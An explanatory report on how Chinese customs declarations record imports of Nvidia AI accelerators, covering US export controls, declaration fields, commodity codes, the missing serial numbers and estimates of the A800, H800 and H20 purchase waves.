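# Chinese customs records and port inspections of Nvidia AI chip imports

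## The chips, the export rules and the Chinese agencies involved

Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most developers of large AI models use. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of them Nvidia may sell to China, and since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged or blocked Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that US rules allow. Some chips have still reached mainland China through importers who declared them to customs and paid the tax, and others through smugglers and intermediaries. The General Administration of Customs, which clears goods at the Chinese border, has records of the declared chips. Those records bear on whether the Chinese government could work out how many AI chips the country holds.

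### AI accelerators, and why people count them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator can do thousands of multiplications at once, where an ordinary processor does a handful. Nvidia developed its accelerators from its graphics processors (GPUs), which use similar parallel arithmetic to draw images. The accelerators come as bare chips, cards or modules, or already installed in a server, often eight to a machine, so one imported server can contain eight accelerators.

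Training a large model takes some total number of arithmetic operations, C. A group of chips supplies them according to a simple product:

C = N × P × u × T

Here N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that peak the developer achieves, and T the length of the training run. P is listed on the chip's data sheet, u is usually between a third and a half, and few developers will wait much more than a few months for a run to finish. N is therefore what separates countries that can train the largest models from those that can't. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would have taken about a year and a half.

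The count is only an approximation, though, and can be badly wrong if it combines different models. Nvidia's H20 has roughly 15% of the peak training speed of its H200, so a million H20s supply about as much training arithmetic as 150,000 H200s. The line between accelerators and graphics cards is also unclear. Nvidia (2026) told investors in a quarterly filing that the French competition authority is questioning whether gaming GPUs and data-centre GPUs are separate products. A later Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cites an October 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful graphics card that US rules allow. A total that counted these cards alongside H200s would be a very poor measure of training capacity.

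Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so the number of chips in China does not equal the computing power they can use. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice with a rule that takes effect after 90 days and requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). These rented chips never cross the Chinese border, so Chinese customs has no reason to know about them.

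### Which chips the US rules stopped, and when

US export rules mostly restrict chips by performance, not by product name. Nvidia's filing lists four of the measures used. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Performance density is TPP relative to the chip's area. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads from its own memory. A chip over the limits needs a US export licence, which is the Commerce Department's permission to sell it to a named buyer.

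Since 2022, the US government has repeatedly set limits on chip exports, Nvidia has built a chip that falls just within them, and the government has then changed the limits. The table shows the result for the models relevant here.

| Model | On sale in China from | US action that stopped sales | US action that reopened them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 | August 2022 notice to Nvidia, then October 2022 rule | Case-by-case licensing, January 2026 |
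| H100 | Never in volume | August 2022 notice to Nvidia, then October 2022 rule | Case-by-case licensing, January 2026 |
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 rule | None by name |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 rule | None by name |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Licence requirement, 9 April 2025 | Licences from August 2025 |
| H200 | Not before 2026 | October 2023 rule, a month before its launch | Announced 8 December 2025; rule released 13 January 2026 |
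| RTX Pro 6000D | Summer 2025 | None | Not needed |
| RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | None | Not needed |

The first restriction came in August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to export the A100 and the new H100 to China. The general rule followed in October and covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the arithmetic speed but slowed the connections, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Fortune (2024) describes these as chips that complied with the restrictions while offering the same advanced capabilities. That slightly overstates their capabilities, because slower connections reduce performance when thousands of chips work on one model, but the chips were close enough to the originals to explain why the Biden administration tightened the rule in October 2023.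 The new version replaced the connection test with thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which restricted both the A800 and the H800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing power than the H800 but very fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. Nvidia could sell it there without a licence for a little over a year. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

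In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20 after all, and the licences began to arrive in August. But the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and sales under those licences came to only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report of February 2026.

The H200 is a more powerful chip than any of the versions made for China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow its sale there in exchange for a 25% fee, as a legal summary on JD Supra recounts. The Commerce Department released the rule putting this into practice on 13 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's briefing, and it took effect two days later. (Sources therefore date the same rule to either the 13th or the 15th.)

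The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still requires exporters to obtain a licence, but officials now judge applications for some chips on their merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the older A100 and H100 fall below both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200, do not. The chip must also be commercially available in the United States, and shipments to China are capped at half the number sold to American users. On a plain reading, a model like the H20 does not qualify, because Nvidia made it for China and has no American sales to measure against.

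Nvidia received its first H200 licences in February 2026, but by November it had stopped shipping again. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast no longer included licensed sales of Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200), according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

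The last two products in the table are the RTX Pro 6000D, a server and workstation card that Nvidia built to stay within the US limits, and the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card with less memory than the RTX 5090D it replaced. No US rule has stopped either card, but both ran into trouble with Chinese authorities.

### The Chinese agencies

Four Chinese bodies come up repeatedly:

- The General Administration of Customs clears goods at the border, collects import taxes and compiles the trade statistics.
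- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security, which gives it a hold over the large internet companies that buy the most chips.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planning agency, with a say over major investment, data centres included.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the electronics and telecoms industries and promotes Chinese chipmakers.

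Of the four agencies, only customs has officers at the ports who can open shipments. The others act through the buyers. In September 2025, for instance, the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several of those companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands. Such an order can stop imports without any change to customs law, and it shows up in customs records only as an absence of declarations.

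A Chinese import approval, meaning the authorities' consent for a buyer to bring a given model into the mainland, may also be no more than something an official told a company, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which agency decided what. The Reuters story on AsiaOne attributes the limits on H200 imports to "Beijing" and mentions the planning commission and the industry ministry only as not having responded to requests for comment. The reporters evidently thought these two were the right agencies to ask, but that does not prove that they make the decision.

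Chinese officials have other ways to put pressure on Nvidia. Nvidia's filing mentions a government action plan that endorses efficiency standards for accelerators in new and renovated data centres, which officials could use to exclude Nvidia's products. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. They said Nvidia had done so by obeying US export controls and therefore offering Chinese customers degraded products. Nvidia said that, as of late July 2026, it could not supply a competitive data-centre chip for wide distribution in China with the approval of both governments.

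### Hong Kong

Hong Kong belongs to China but is a separate customs territory under Article 116 of the Basic Law, its constitution, and it runs its own customs service. Chips that are flown to Hong Kong and stored in a warehouse there have not yet entered the mainland. They enter it only when they cross the boundary to Shenzhen or another mainland port, and the importer must then declare them to the General Administration of Customs, just as if they had come from Taiwan or California.

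The US licence requirements that Nvidia describes apply to "China (including Hong Kong and Macau)". The US Commerce Department therefore treats a chip in a Hong Kong or Macau warehouse as already exported to China, even though Chinese customs does not yet count it as having arrived.

Nvidia's exports can greatly exceed the number of chips that reach the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the AsiaOne story, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland in early November 2026. If they are right, an estimate of the mainland's stock based on Nvidia's exports would be about 600,000 chips too high. Many of these chips may not move soon. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

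Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse aren't necessarily bound for the mainland, because Nvidia stores a substantial part of its products in the city and distributes them from there to other markets. When the US restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, it gave Nvidia permission to keep handling orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

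### Two meanings of "smuggled"

American and Chinese officials use "smuggling" differently, and a chip can be smuggled in either sense without being smuggled in the other. American officials usually mean export-control evasion, which is sending a chip to China without the licence that US law requires. Chinese customs officers mean undeclared import, which is hiding goods or describing them falsely to get them past Chinese customs and avoid a tax or an import restriction.

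Suppose a distributor in Malaysia buys a server containing eight H100s, assures the manufacturer that it will stay in Kuala Lumpur, and then sells it to a company in Shenzhen without a US licence. The distributor has broken US law, but Chinese customs does not enforce American export controls. The Shenzhen company files an accurate import declaration, listing the server, its eight H100s and the price it paid, and pays the 13% value-added tax. The General Administration of Customs now has a record of all eight chips, even if the US Commerce Department believes they are still in Malaysia.

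US rules allow the sale of the RTX 5090D V2 to China, but someone who carries a few from Hong Kong to Shenzhen in a suitcase without declaring them to customs has still broken Chinese law. Those cards don't appear in Chinese customs records.

Customs records give an accurate count of chips only if someone declared them truthfully, and news reports rarely establish that. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. Reuters did not report how many there were or whether anyone declared them on arrival, so readers can't tell whether those chips are in the customs database.

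Importers have two obvious reasons to hide chips from Chinese customs. The first is to avoid value-added tax, which comes to 260,000 yuan on a server worth 2 million yuan, roughly the price of one with eight H200s in late 2025. The second arose when Chinese officials began withholding approval for particular models, which meant that a truthful declaration could keep the goods out of the country. Before then, the government had no objection to Nvidia's chips, and an importer who declared them truthfully only had to pay the tax.

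## What a Chinese import declaration records about an AI chip

When an importer truthfully declares an AI accelerator, Chinese customs learns who bought the goods, who sold them, roughly where they are going, what model they are and what they cost. The form has no field for the number of accelerators inside a server or for a processor's serial number.

The importer or its broker files the declaration, normally electronically. Under the General Administration of Customs' *Provisions on Declaring Imports and Exports* (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, a filing consists of the form and its supporting documents. The agency's Announcement No. 18 (2019) gives instructions for each field. Haikou Customs (2026), the customs office for Hainan, was still telling importers to follow it in February 2026. A slightly older draft manual, the *Guide to Entering Declaration Items* (2018), lists 76 basic items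 and 29 on inspection and quarantine, but only about twenty of these 105 items matter for a chip.

### Buyer, seller and declared user

The declaration lists the importer, which is the Chinese company that signed the purchase contract and is carrying it out. If one company signed the contract and another is carrying it out, the form lists the one carrying it out. It also lists that company's 18-digit unified social credit code, the registration number that Chinese companies use with the tax office and other agencies. Customs can use this number to find everything a company has declared, however it spelled its name.

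The foreign seller is usually the other party to the contract. For a server bought from a distributor in Malaysia, that means the distributor. Nvidia's name appears only in the description of the goods, if at all. The importer must also state whether buyer and seller are related, for instance because one controls the other or owns at least 5% of its voting shares. A Chinese company that buys chips through its own Singapore subsidiary therefore has to answer yes. (Importers of goods still under bond can skip this question.)

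The declared user field comes closest to identifying who will run the chips. Announcement No. 18 defines the declared user as the known final consumer or user of the goods in China, and includes both companies that import goods themselves and companies that hire a trading firm to import for them. A trading firm that buys servers on its own account is in the first group, so it enters its own name. The customs record then lists it as the final user, even if it sells the servers a week later without ever using them.

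On a stricter reading, if the trader already has a signed order from a cloud company when the servers arrive, the cloud company is surely the "known" final user. But the list has no exception for goods bought to resell, so a trader who would rather not name a customer can cite the list.

If the cloud company instead hires the same trader as its agent, the declaration has to name the cloud company and give its 18-digit number. Customs would know the eventual user only when the trader acts as an agent, even though the servers, trader and user could be the same in both cases.

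### Where the goods came from and where they are going

The form has several fields for foreign places, and they can all differ. The country of origin is where the goods were made, under China's rules of origin. The trading country is where the importer bought them. The country of dispatch is where the journey to China began or, if the goods were sold at a stop along the way, where that sale took place. Importers also enter the first foreign port where the goods were loaded and the last foreign port before China.

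These rules affect what customs can see of trade through Hong Kong, which has its own entry in the country fields. If a manufacturer sells a server to a buyer in Shenzhen and ships it from Taipei by air to Hong Kong and then by truck, all under that one sale, the country of dispatch is Taiwan and Hong Kong appears only as the last port. If a Hong Kong dealer buys the server and resells it there, the country of dispatch is Hong Kong, and that field doesn't show where the server was shipped from before.

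The importer enters a destination in China down to the county or city district. This is precise enough to be useful, since a rural county may have only one or two large data centres. But under the rule, the destination can be either the place where the goods will be used or the place where they will finally arrive, defined as the area where the final user is located. A Beijing company with a data centre in Inner Mongolia could reasonably enter either location. If the importer doesn't know who the final user will be, it enters the location of the last recipient it knows of, which for a trader may be its own office.

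### Goods in bonded zones

A bonded zone is a fenced area where companies can store or process foreign goods before paying import tax. Chips in a bonded zone are physically in mainland China, but the customs record shows less about who will use them.

A company in the zone files a slightly different form, called a record list, under the same rules. The declared user is the company operating inside the zone, which may be just a warehouse, and the destination is the area the zone belongs to. For example, if a logistics firm stores 500 accelerators in a zone in Shenzhen for a customer in Hangzhou, the first record lists the logistics firm as the user and Shenzhen as the destination. For goods in a bonded warehouse outside such a zone, the declared user is the warehouse.

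The customer's name can appear when the chips leave the bonded zone, because the company taking them out has to file an ordinary import declaration. This second form gives the country of dispatch as "China", since the goods aren't crossing the border this time, and a special transport code shows that they came out of a bonded zone. Finding out both where the chips came from and who received them requires both records, but adding the two together would count the same chips twice in a national total.

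### One accelerator, several possible codes

The commodity code determines which line of the trade statistics a chip is counted under. It has ten digits. The first eight come from China's tariff and its statistical catalogue, and the first six of those follow the international Harmonized System. Customs adds the last two digits for its own purposes.

An accelerator doesn't have one code of its own, because the classification depends on the form in which it arrives.

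| What arrives | Likely code | What the code covers | Likely unit of quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers | Pieces |
| Card or module, treated as a separate unit of a computer | 8471.80 | Other units of data-processing machines | Units |
| Card or module, treated as a part | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Probably kilograms |
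| Complete server | 8471.50 | Processing units | Machines |

The wording appears in the World Customs Organization's international *Harmonized System*. Every member country uses the same six-digit codes, so the list on Vanuatu's Single Window, a trade portal, shows how the computer codes divide. That list also has one code for machines with a processor, an input unit and an output unit in one housing (8471.41) and another for computers presented as whole systems (8471.49). A server, or a rack of them, could arguably fall under either.

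Bare chips and complete servers are fairly easy to classify. A bare processor is an integrated circuit. A server meets the legal definition of a data-processing machine because it stores programs, lets users program it freely, does arithmetic, and runs programs without a person intervening. The US International Trade Commission reproduces this definition in its tariff schedule.

The card or module in between is harder to classify, because there seem to be reasonable arguments for calling it either a computing machine or a part. Under the tariff notes, a computer can consist of separate units, and a unit can itself count as a computing machine if it is used mainly with computers, connects to the central processor and exchanges data in a form the computer can use. An accelerator card meets all three conditions. But it does nothing until someone installs it in a host machine, which makes it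 look more like a part.

An official decision would settle the classification, but the latest batch from Chinese customs, Announcement No. 259 (2025), has none on chips, cards or servers. Its 17 decisions cover goods such as mozzarella and blood-sugar test strips. Two of them show how small a difference can change a product's classification. Customs classified a glass shower door with aluminium edging as an article of glass, but a similar shower enclosure with a full stainless-steel frame as a steel structure.

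Importers have little money at stake in the choice of code. Trade lookup sites show zero import duty at the normal rate and 13% value-added tax for one code under each of the three headings, covering security chips (on JCtrans' *security chip* page), large computers and office-machine parts. An accelerator would probably get a neighbouring code, so these rates are only suggestive. If the rates are the same for accelerators, an importer saves no tax by picking the wrong code, but customs also loses no revenue from inconsistent choices and has less reason to correct them, so two honest importers could declare identical cards under different codes for years.

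Customs could create a dedicated code for accelerators. It already splits ten-digit codes when a tax policy covers only some of the goods in a tariff line, according to Announcement No. 260 (2025). Announcement No. 135 (2022) gives electric breast pumps, raw donkey hides and flight data recorders as examples of goods with their own codes. The United States separates bare graphics processors from other chips, according to a copy of its tariff schedule titled *8542 Electronic integrated circuits*.

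China has a ten-digit code, 8471491010, for high-performance computers presented as systems (*High-performance digital computers presented as systems*, 2026). It applies above an "adjusted peak performance" of 8.0 weighted teraflops, an old export-control measure that counts the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations. The H20 is weak at that arithmetic, so it isn't clear that a server with eight of them would pass the threshold and be counted under this code.

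### Description, quantity, price and licences

The description can identify the model of the goods, while the code gives only their category. Importers write the name of the goods on one line and the specification and model on another. Announcement No. 18 requires the entry to match the contract and invoice and to give enough detail for customs to classify the goods, check the price and apply any licensing rules.

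A separate customs catalogue lists the details required for each code. For the security-chip code, JCtrans lists details including the chip's function, brand and model, whether it is already in its package, and the country where the wafer was made. For the office-machine parts, the lookup page *Parts of other office machines* (2026) includes the brand, the model and the machines the part fits. Neither list includes a serial number. Both include a GTIN, the number encoded in a retail barcode, but every unit of a product has the same GTIN.

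The record of a card sold on its own should include its model name, such as "H20" or "RTX 5090D V2". For a server, the form may show the server maker's model name instead, and whether the accelerators appear depends on how much detail the importer gives.

Customs now gets a chip's model earlier than it used to. Importers can choose a two-step procedure, in which they file a short declaration, collect the goods, and complete the form within 14 days of the goods' arrival. The short declaration used to require only a six-digit code, not the model. Announcement No. 44 (2025) added the specification and model and lengthened the code to ten digits, at first in a pilot. Customs then extended the procedure to all its offices from 16 June 2025, according to *GAC to Implement "Two-Step Declaration" Customs Clearance Model Nationwide*. An officer at the port can therefore search for a particular Nvidia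 model before the goods leave, but the entry may be false. The port inspections of autumn 2025 were partly about whether such entries were true.

A declaration lists quantity on up to three lines. The first two use the official units for the customs code, and the third uses the unit the buyer and seller agreed on. For office-machine parts, the only official unit is the kilogram. Computer parts probably work the same way. If so, a shipment of accelerator cards declared as parts is listed by weight on the first line, and the number of cards appears only on the third.

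Two further rules can obscure what a shipment contains. When several kinds of goods arrive together on one bill of lading for one importer, and the classification rules put them all under one code, the importer must declare them together. An importer might therefore enter a server and the accelerator boards that go inside it as a single item. The importer also counts an incomplete machine as a complete one if it is close enough to finished that the rules treat it as complete. A server shell without accelerators could therefore be counted as one server, just like a full one.

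The importer also enters the unit price, total price and currency. Price is a good clue to whether a server contains AI accelerators, because they make up most of the cost of an AI server and an ordinary server is many times cheaper.

The last relevant field is for a licence number, which is probably blank for an accelerator. China requires "automatic" import licences, which officials generally grant and use to monitor trade, for 46 kinds of goods, from beef to aircraft. The commerce ministry and customs list them in the *Catalogue of Goods Subject to Automatic Import Licensing* (2025), which applies to 2026. None of its codes falls under the headings for computers, computer parts or integrated circuits. The catalogue does include one kind of switch made specifically to link high-performance computers, so a company importing a whole computing cluster might need a licence for some of its networking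 equipment but not for its processors. A second list, the *Catalogue of Goods Subject to Import Licences* (2025), is based partly on rules about ozone-depleting substances and used machinery.

Chinese officials' informal approvals of Nvidia's chips come with no such number, so a buyer could fill in this field the same way with or without permission.

### No serial numbers

Customs collects serial numbers for some goods. Importers of motor vehicles with China's compulsory safety certification must enter each vehicle's identification number and its engine or motor number. The form also has a field for the unique number painted on each shipping container. Announcement No. 18 has no equivalent serial number requirement for processors.

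Nvidia gives its products serial numbers, so recording them on an import declaration is technically possible. Cars are a special case because the authorities register each one and want to know that it entered the country legally, whereas nobody in China registers processors that way.

Because of this gap, customs can't use the form to connect a chip in a data centre with the declaration that covered it. If police found 200 H20s in a warehouse and the owner produced a declaration for 200 H20s, the numbers would match, but the declaration might belong to a different 200. If the US Commerce Department provided a list of diverted chips by serial number, customs would find no matches in the declaration fields.

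Supporting documents such as packing lists might help, because packing lists for expensive equipment often include serial numbers and customs could ask an importer for the list. But officers would have to check the lists shipment by shipment, and importers may have left out the numbers if they had no duty to include them.

### An invented example: 125 servers with 1,000 chips

The company, deal and prices in this example are invented. In 2024, when US rules allowed the H20, Pearl Delta Trading of Shenzhen buys 125 servers from a distributor in Singapore. Each contains eight H20s, so there are 1,000 in all, and each server costs 1 million yuan. The manufacturer built the servers in Taiwan, and they travel through Hong Kong without being sold there. Pearl Delta buys them on its own account and plans to sell them to three cloud companies. Its declaration would look something like this:

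| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Importer | Pearl Delta Trading, with its 18-digit number |
| Declared user | Pearl Delta Trading |
| Foreign seller | The Singapore distributor |
| Trading country | Singapore |
| Countries of origin and dispatch | Taiwan |
| Last foreign port | Hong Kong |
| Destination | Futian District, Shenzhen |
| Commodity code | Probably one beginning 8471.50 |
| Name and specification | Server, with the maker's brand and model number |
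| Quantity | 125 machines, plus their weight |
| Price | 1 million yuan each, 125 million yuan in total |
| Licence number | Blank |

At 13%, the value-added tax comes to 16.25 million yuan. The declaration is complete and honest, and the number 1,000 isn't in it.

A customs officer could still work out how many accelerators the shipment contains. If the maker sells that model only with eight H20s, the 125 servers contain 1,000 of them. If the model also comes with four accelerators, or with a different kind, the officer needs the invoice or a fuller description. The price would also help, since a server without accelerators would cost far less than 1 million yuan. Checking one shipment this way might take a few minutes. Checking every server imported since 2022 would be a much larger task, and customs would need a reference table of server models.

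The declaration would not list the three cloud companies, because Pearl Delta is both the importer and the declared user. It also would not show that the servers went on to Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, or that one buyer later removed 80 of the chips and sold them separately. Those sales happen inside China after import and involve no customs form. The tax authorities might have invoices for them.

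Small changes to the deal would alter the record. If one of the cloud companies had hired Pearl Delta as its agent, customs would have recorded the cloud company's name. If the servers had gone into a bonded warehouse first, customs would initially have recorded the warehouse's name. If Pearl Delta had imported only the 125 circuit boards with the H20s mounted on them, and declared them as computer parts, the official quantity might be in kilograms. At an invented weight of 40 kg per board, the declaration would list 5,000 kg of parts and give the 125 boards on the line for the seller's own unit.

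### What customs publishes

The example so far describes the internal record. Customs publishes only totals, mainly the quantity and value of imports by commodity code and country. These totals leave out the importer, the declared user, the seller and the model. They also use the statistical catalogue's eight-digit codes, so a special ten-digit code for AI servers would help customs' own analysts more than outsiders.

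Pearl Delta's 125 servers would therefore disappear into a line with many other machines. Say that in the same month other companies import 10,000 ordinary servers from Taiwan under the same code, at 50,000 yuan each (these numbers are invented as well). The published line would then be:

10,125 machines, worth 500 million + 125 million = 625 million yuan

Pearl Delta's shipment raises the average price from 50,000 yuan to about 61,700. An outside analyst would notice the 23% jump and might suspect AI servers, but more expensive memory or a few very large database machines could cause the same increase. Even an analyst who was sure that AI servers were the cause would have to guess the price of each one to estimate how many there were, and couldn't tell H20s from other accelerators.

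Much of the public argument about China's chip imports relies on totals like these. Customs can also read the underlying declarations, which list the brand, model number, price and importer's name for the same 125 servers.

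## Declared bulk purchases of the A800, H800 and H20

Chinese internet companies legally bought Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 in bulk from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from early 2024 to April 2025. Both periods ended when the US government stopped the sales. Importers very probably declared almost all of these chips to Chinese customs, but the evidence is indirect, and the published trade statistics don't show how many arrived.

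News reports often confuse orders, shipments and arrivals. An order is a request for chips that the seller may never fill. A shipment is a batch that Nvidia has handed to its customer, often a server maker outside mainland China. An arrival is a chip that has entered the mainland, and only arrivals produce an import declaration. Each wave ended with billions of dollars of orders unfilled, so counting orders as arrivals greatly overstates the number of chips in the country.

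### The A800 and H800, late 2022 to October 2023

The October 2022 rule set its limit on connections between chips at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which was the A100's speed. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 on the A800. The H800 also ran at 400, down from 900 on the H100.

The cut in transfer speed between chips matters mostly in training, because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results. Moving 60 gigabytes takes 0.1 seconds at the A100's speed and 0.15 seconds at the A800's. Developers can hide part of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. Chinese companies therefore lost some training speed but still wanted the chips badly.

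In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, according to a Financial Times story that Today in the Markets reposted as *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ByteDance had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million.

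Both A800 figures work out to about $10,000 per chip. At that price, the $4 billion would have bought 400,000 chips, but the number was probably lower if the orders included the more expensive H800.

The buyers feared both a new US rule and a worldwide shortage. Early in 2023 most Chinese internet groups had fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training large language models, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. One distributor told the paper that the price of A800s held by distributors had since risen more than 50%.

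Other outlets repeated the $5 billion figure without adding much evidence. The Reuters story in Malay Mail (2023) attributes it to the Financial Times. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but told Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

Better support came that October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2024. TechNode's (2023) summary of the story lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu among the buyers. The Financial Times had given a similar figure, but for deliveries due in 2023 and 2024 together. If both figures are right, orders for the two years came to more than $6 billion. The 2024 orders may have grown between August and October, or the Journal may have counted more buyers.

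Nvidia shipped much less than that. It had finished delivering its 2023 orders and was trying to ship some 2024 orders early, according to the Journal article that World Trade Scanner reposted as *Nvidia's $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. The company expected to have until mid-November, when the new rule would take effect, but on 23 October the US government told it to stop immediately. The halt covered the A800, the H800 and the L40S, a chip that some Chinese firms had ordered as a safeguard, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations*.

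The four companies' 100,000 A800s had therefore probably shipped by the time sales stopped. Total shipments in the wave were higher, because that number leaves out the H800s, the chips bought by other Chinese companies and whatever part of the 2024 orders Nvidia sent early. None of the reports gives enough detail to estimate these amounts.

Some direct evidence shows that chips reached their users. Tencent's cloud business began renting out a cluster of H800 servers in April 2023. Two people close to Alibaba told the Financial Times that its cloud business had received thousands of H800s, and ByteDance's cloud business was offering A800s.

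The A800s and H800s these companies bought almost certainly went to the mainland, apart from some that may have stayed in Hong Kong. The companies also have data centres abroad, but the 2022 rule applied according to a chip's destination, regardless of who owned the data centre. Alibaba could therefore still buy full-speed A100s and H100s for its foreign sites and had little reason to put slower chips there.

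### The H20, early 2024 to April 2025

Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for around $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025). That is about $12,000 per chip. The estimate doesn't break the total down by buyer.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on the value. China provided about 13.1% of the company's revenue in the year to 26 January 2025, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $130.5 billion, so its Chinese revenue was about $17 billion. H20 sales of $12 billion would leave about $5 billion for gaming cards, networking equipment and everything else, which is plausible. The check is weak because Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by billing location.

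Orders rose sharply in early 2025. DeepSeek's low-cost models had become popular, and companies needed chips to run them. Tencent, for example, began adding DeepSeek to its messaging app WeChat in February.

The large buyers also expected the US government to stop H20 sales and had begun preparing in 2024. An executive at a Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance". ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together asked Nvidia to deliver about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. A second source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth before the US acted.

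Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, a story for the news site The Information, gave a higher figure of at least $16 billion in orders for the first three months of 2025. A Reuters report in The Standard attributed the figure to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. It covers Chinese companies in general, so it probably includes most of the $12 billion from the three largest buyers, and adding the two would count many chips twice.

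Nvidia's own figures for this period are more reliable than the leaks. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to US regulators, lists $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all from before the new licence requirement. Its results announcement says it could not ship another $2.5 billion in that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next. The table converts all these amounts into chips at the 2024 price of $12,000 each, so the chip numbers are approximate.

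| Figure | Amount | Approximate chips | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu's total, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | 1.3 million | Orders |
| Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than $12 billion | 1 million | Orders |
| H20 sales, 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | Shipments |
| H20s Nvidia couldn't ship that quarter | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | Lost shipments |
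| H20 revenue Nvidia expected to lose the next quarter | About $8 billion | 670,000 | Lost shipments, forecast |

Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to Liu's $16 billion. The $8 billion may include the $2.5 billion that slipped from the previous quarter, in which case the total is $12.6 billion. Either way, Nvidia seems to have planned for sales of about the size that the leaked orders implied. It shipped less than a third of what Liu's sources said Chinese companies had ordered, but that was still a lot for about ten weeks. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the whole third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

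Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase obligations, less than the $5.5 billion it had expected because it could reuse some of the materials. The charge covers H20s that Nvidia still held and supplies it had promised to buy, so it can't be used to estimate how many chips reached China. Dividing it by $12,000 wouldn't give the number of unsold chips either, because the charge reflects Nvidia's costs rather than its selling prices and includes components for unfinished chips.

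Nvidia sold some of that H20 inventory outside China in the following quarter, with a $180 million benefit to its results, according to Fortune (2025). An estimate of China's stock based on the number of H20s manufactured would have to subtract these chips.

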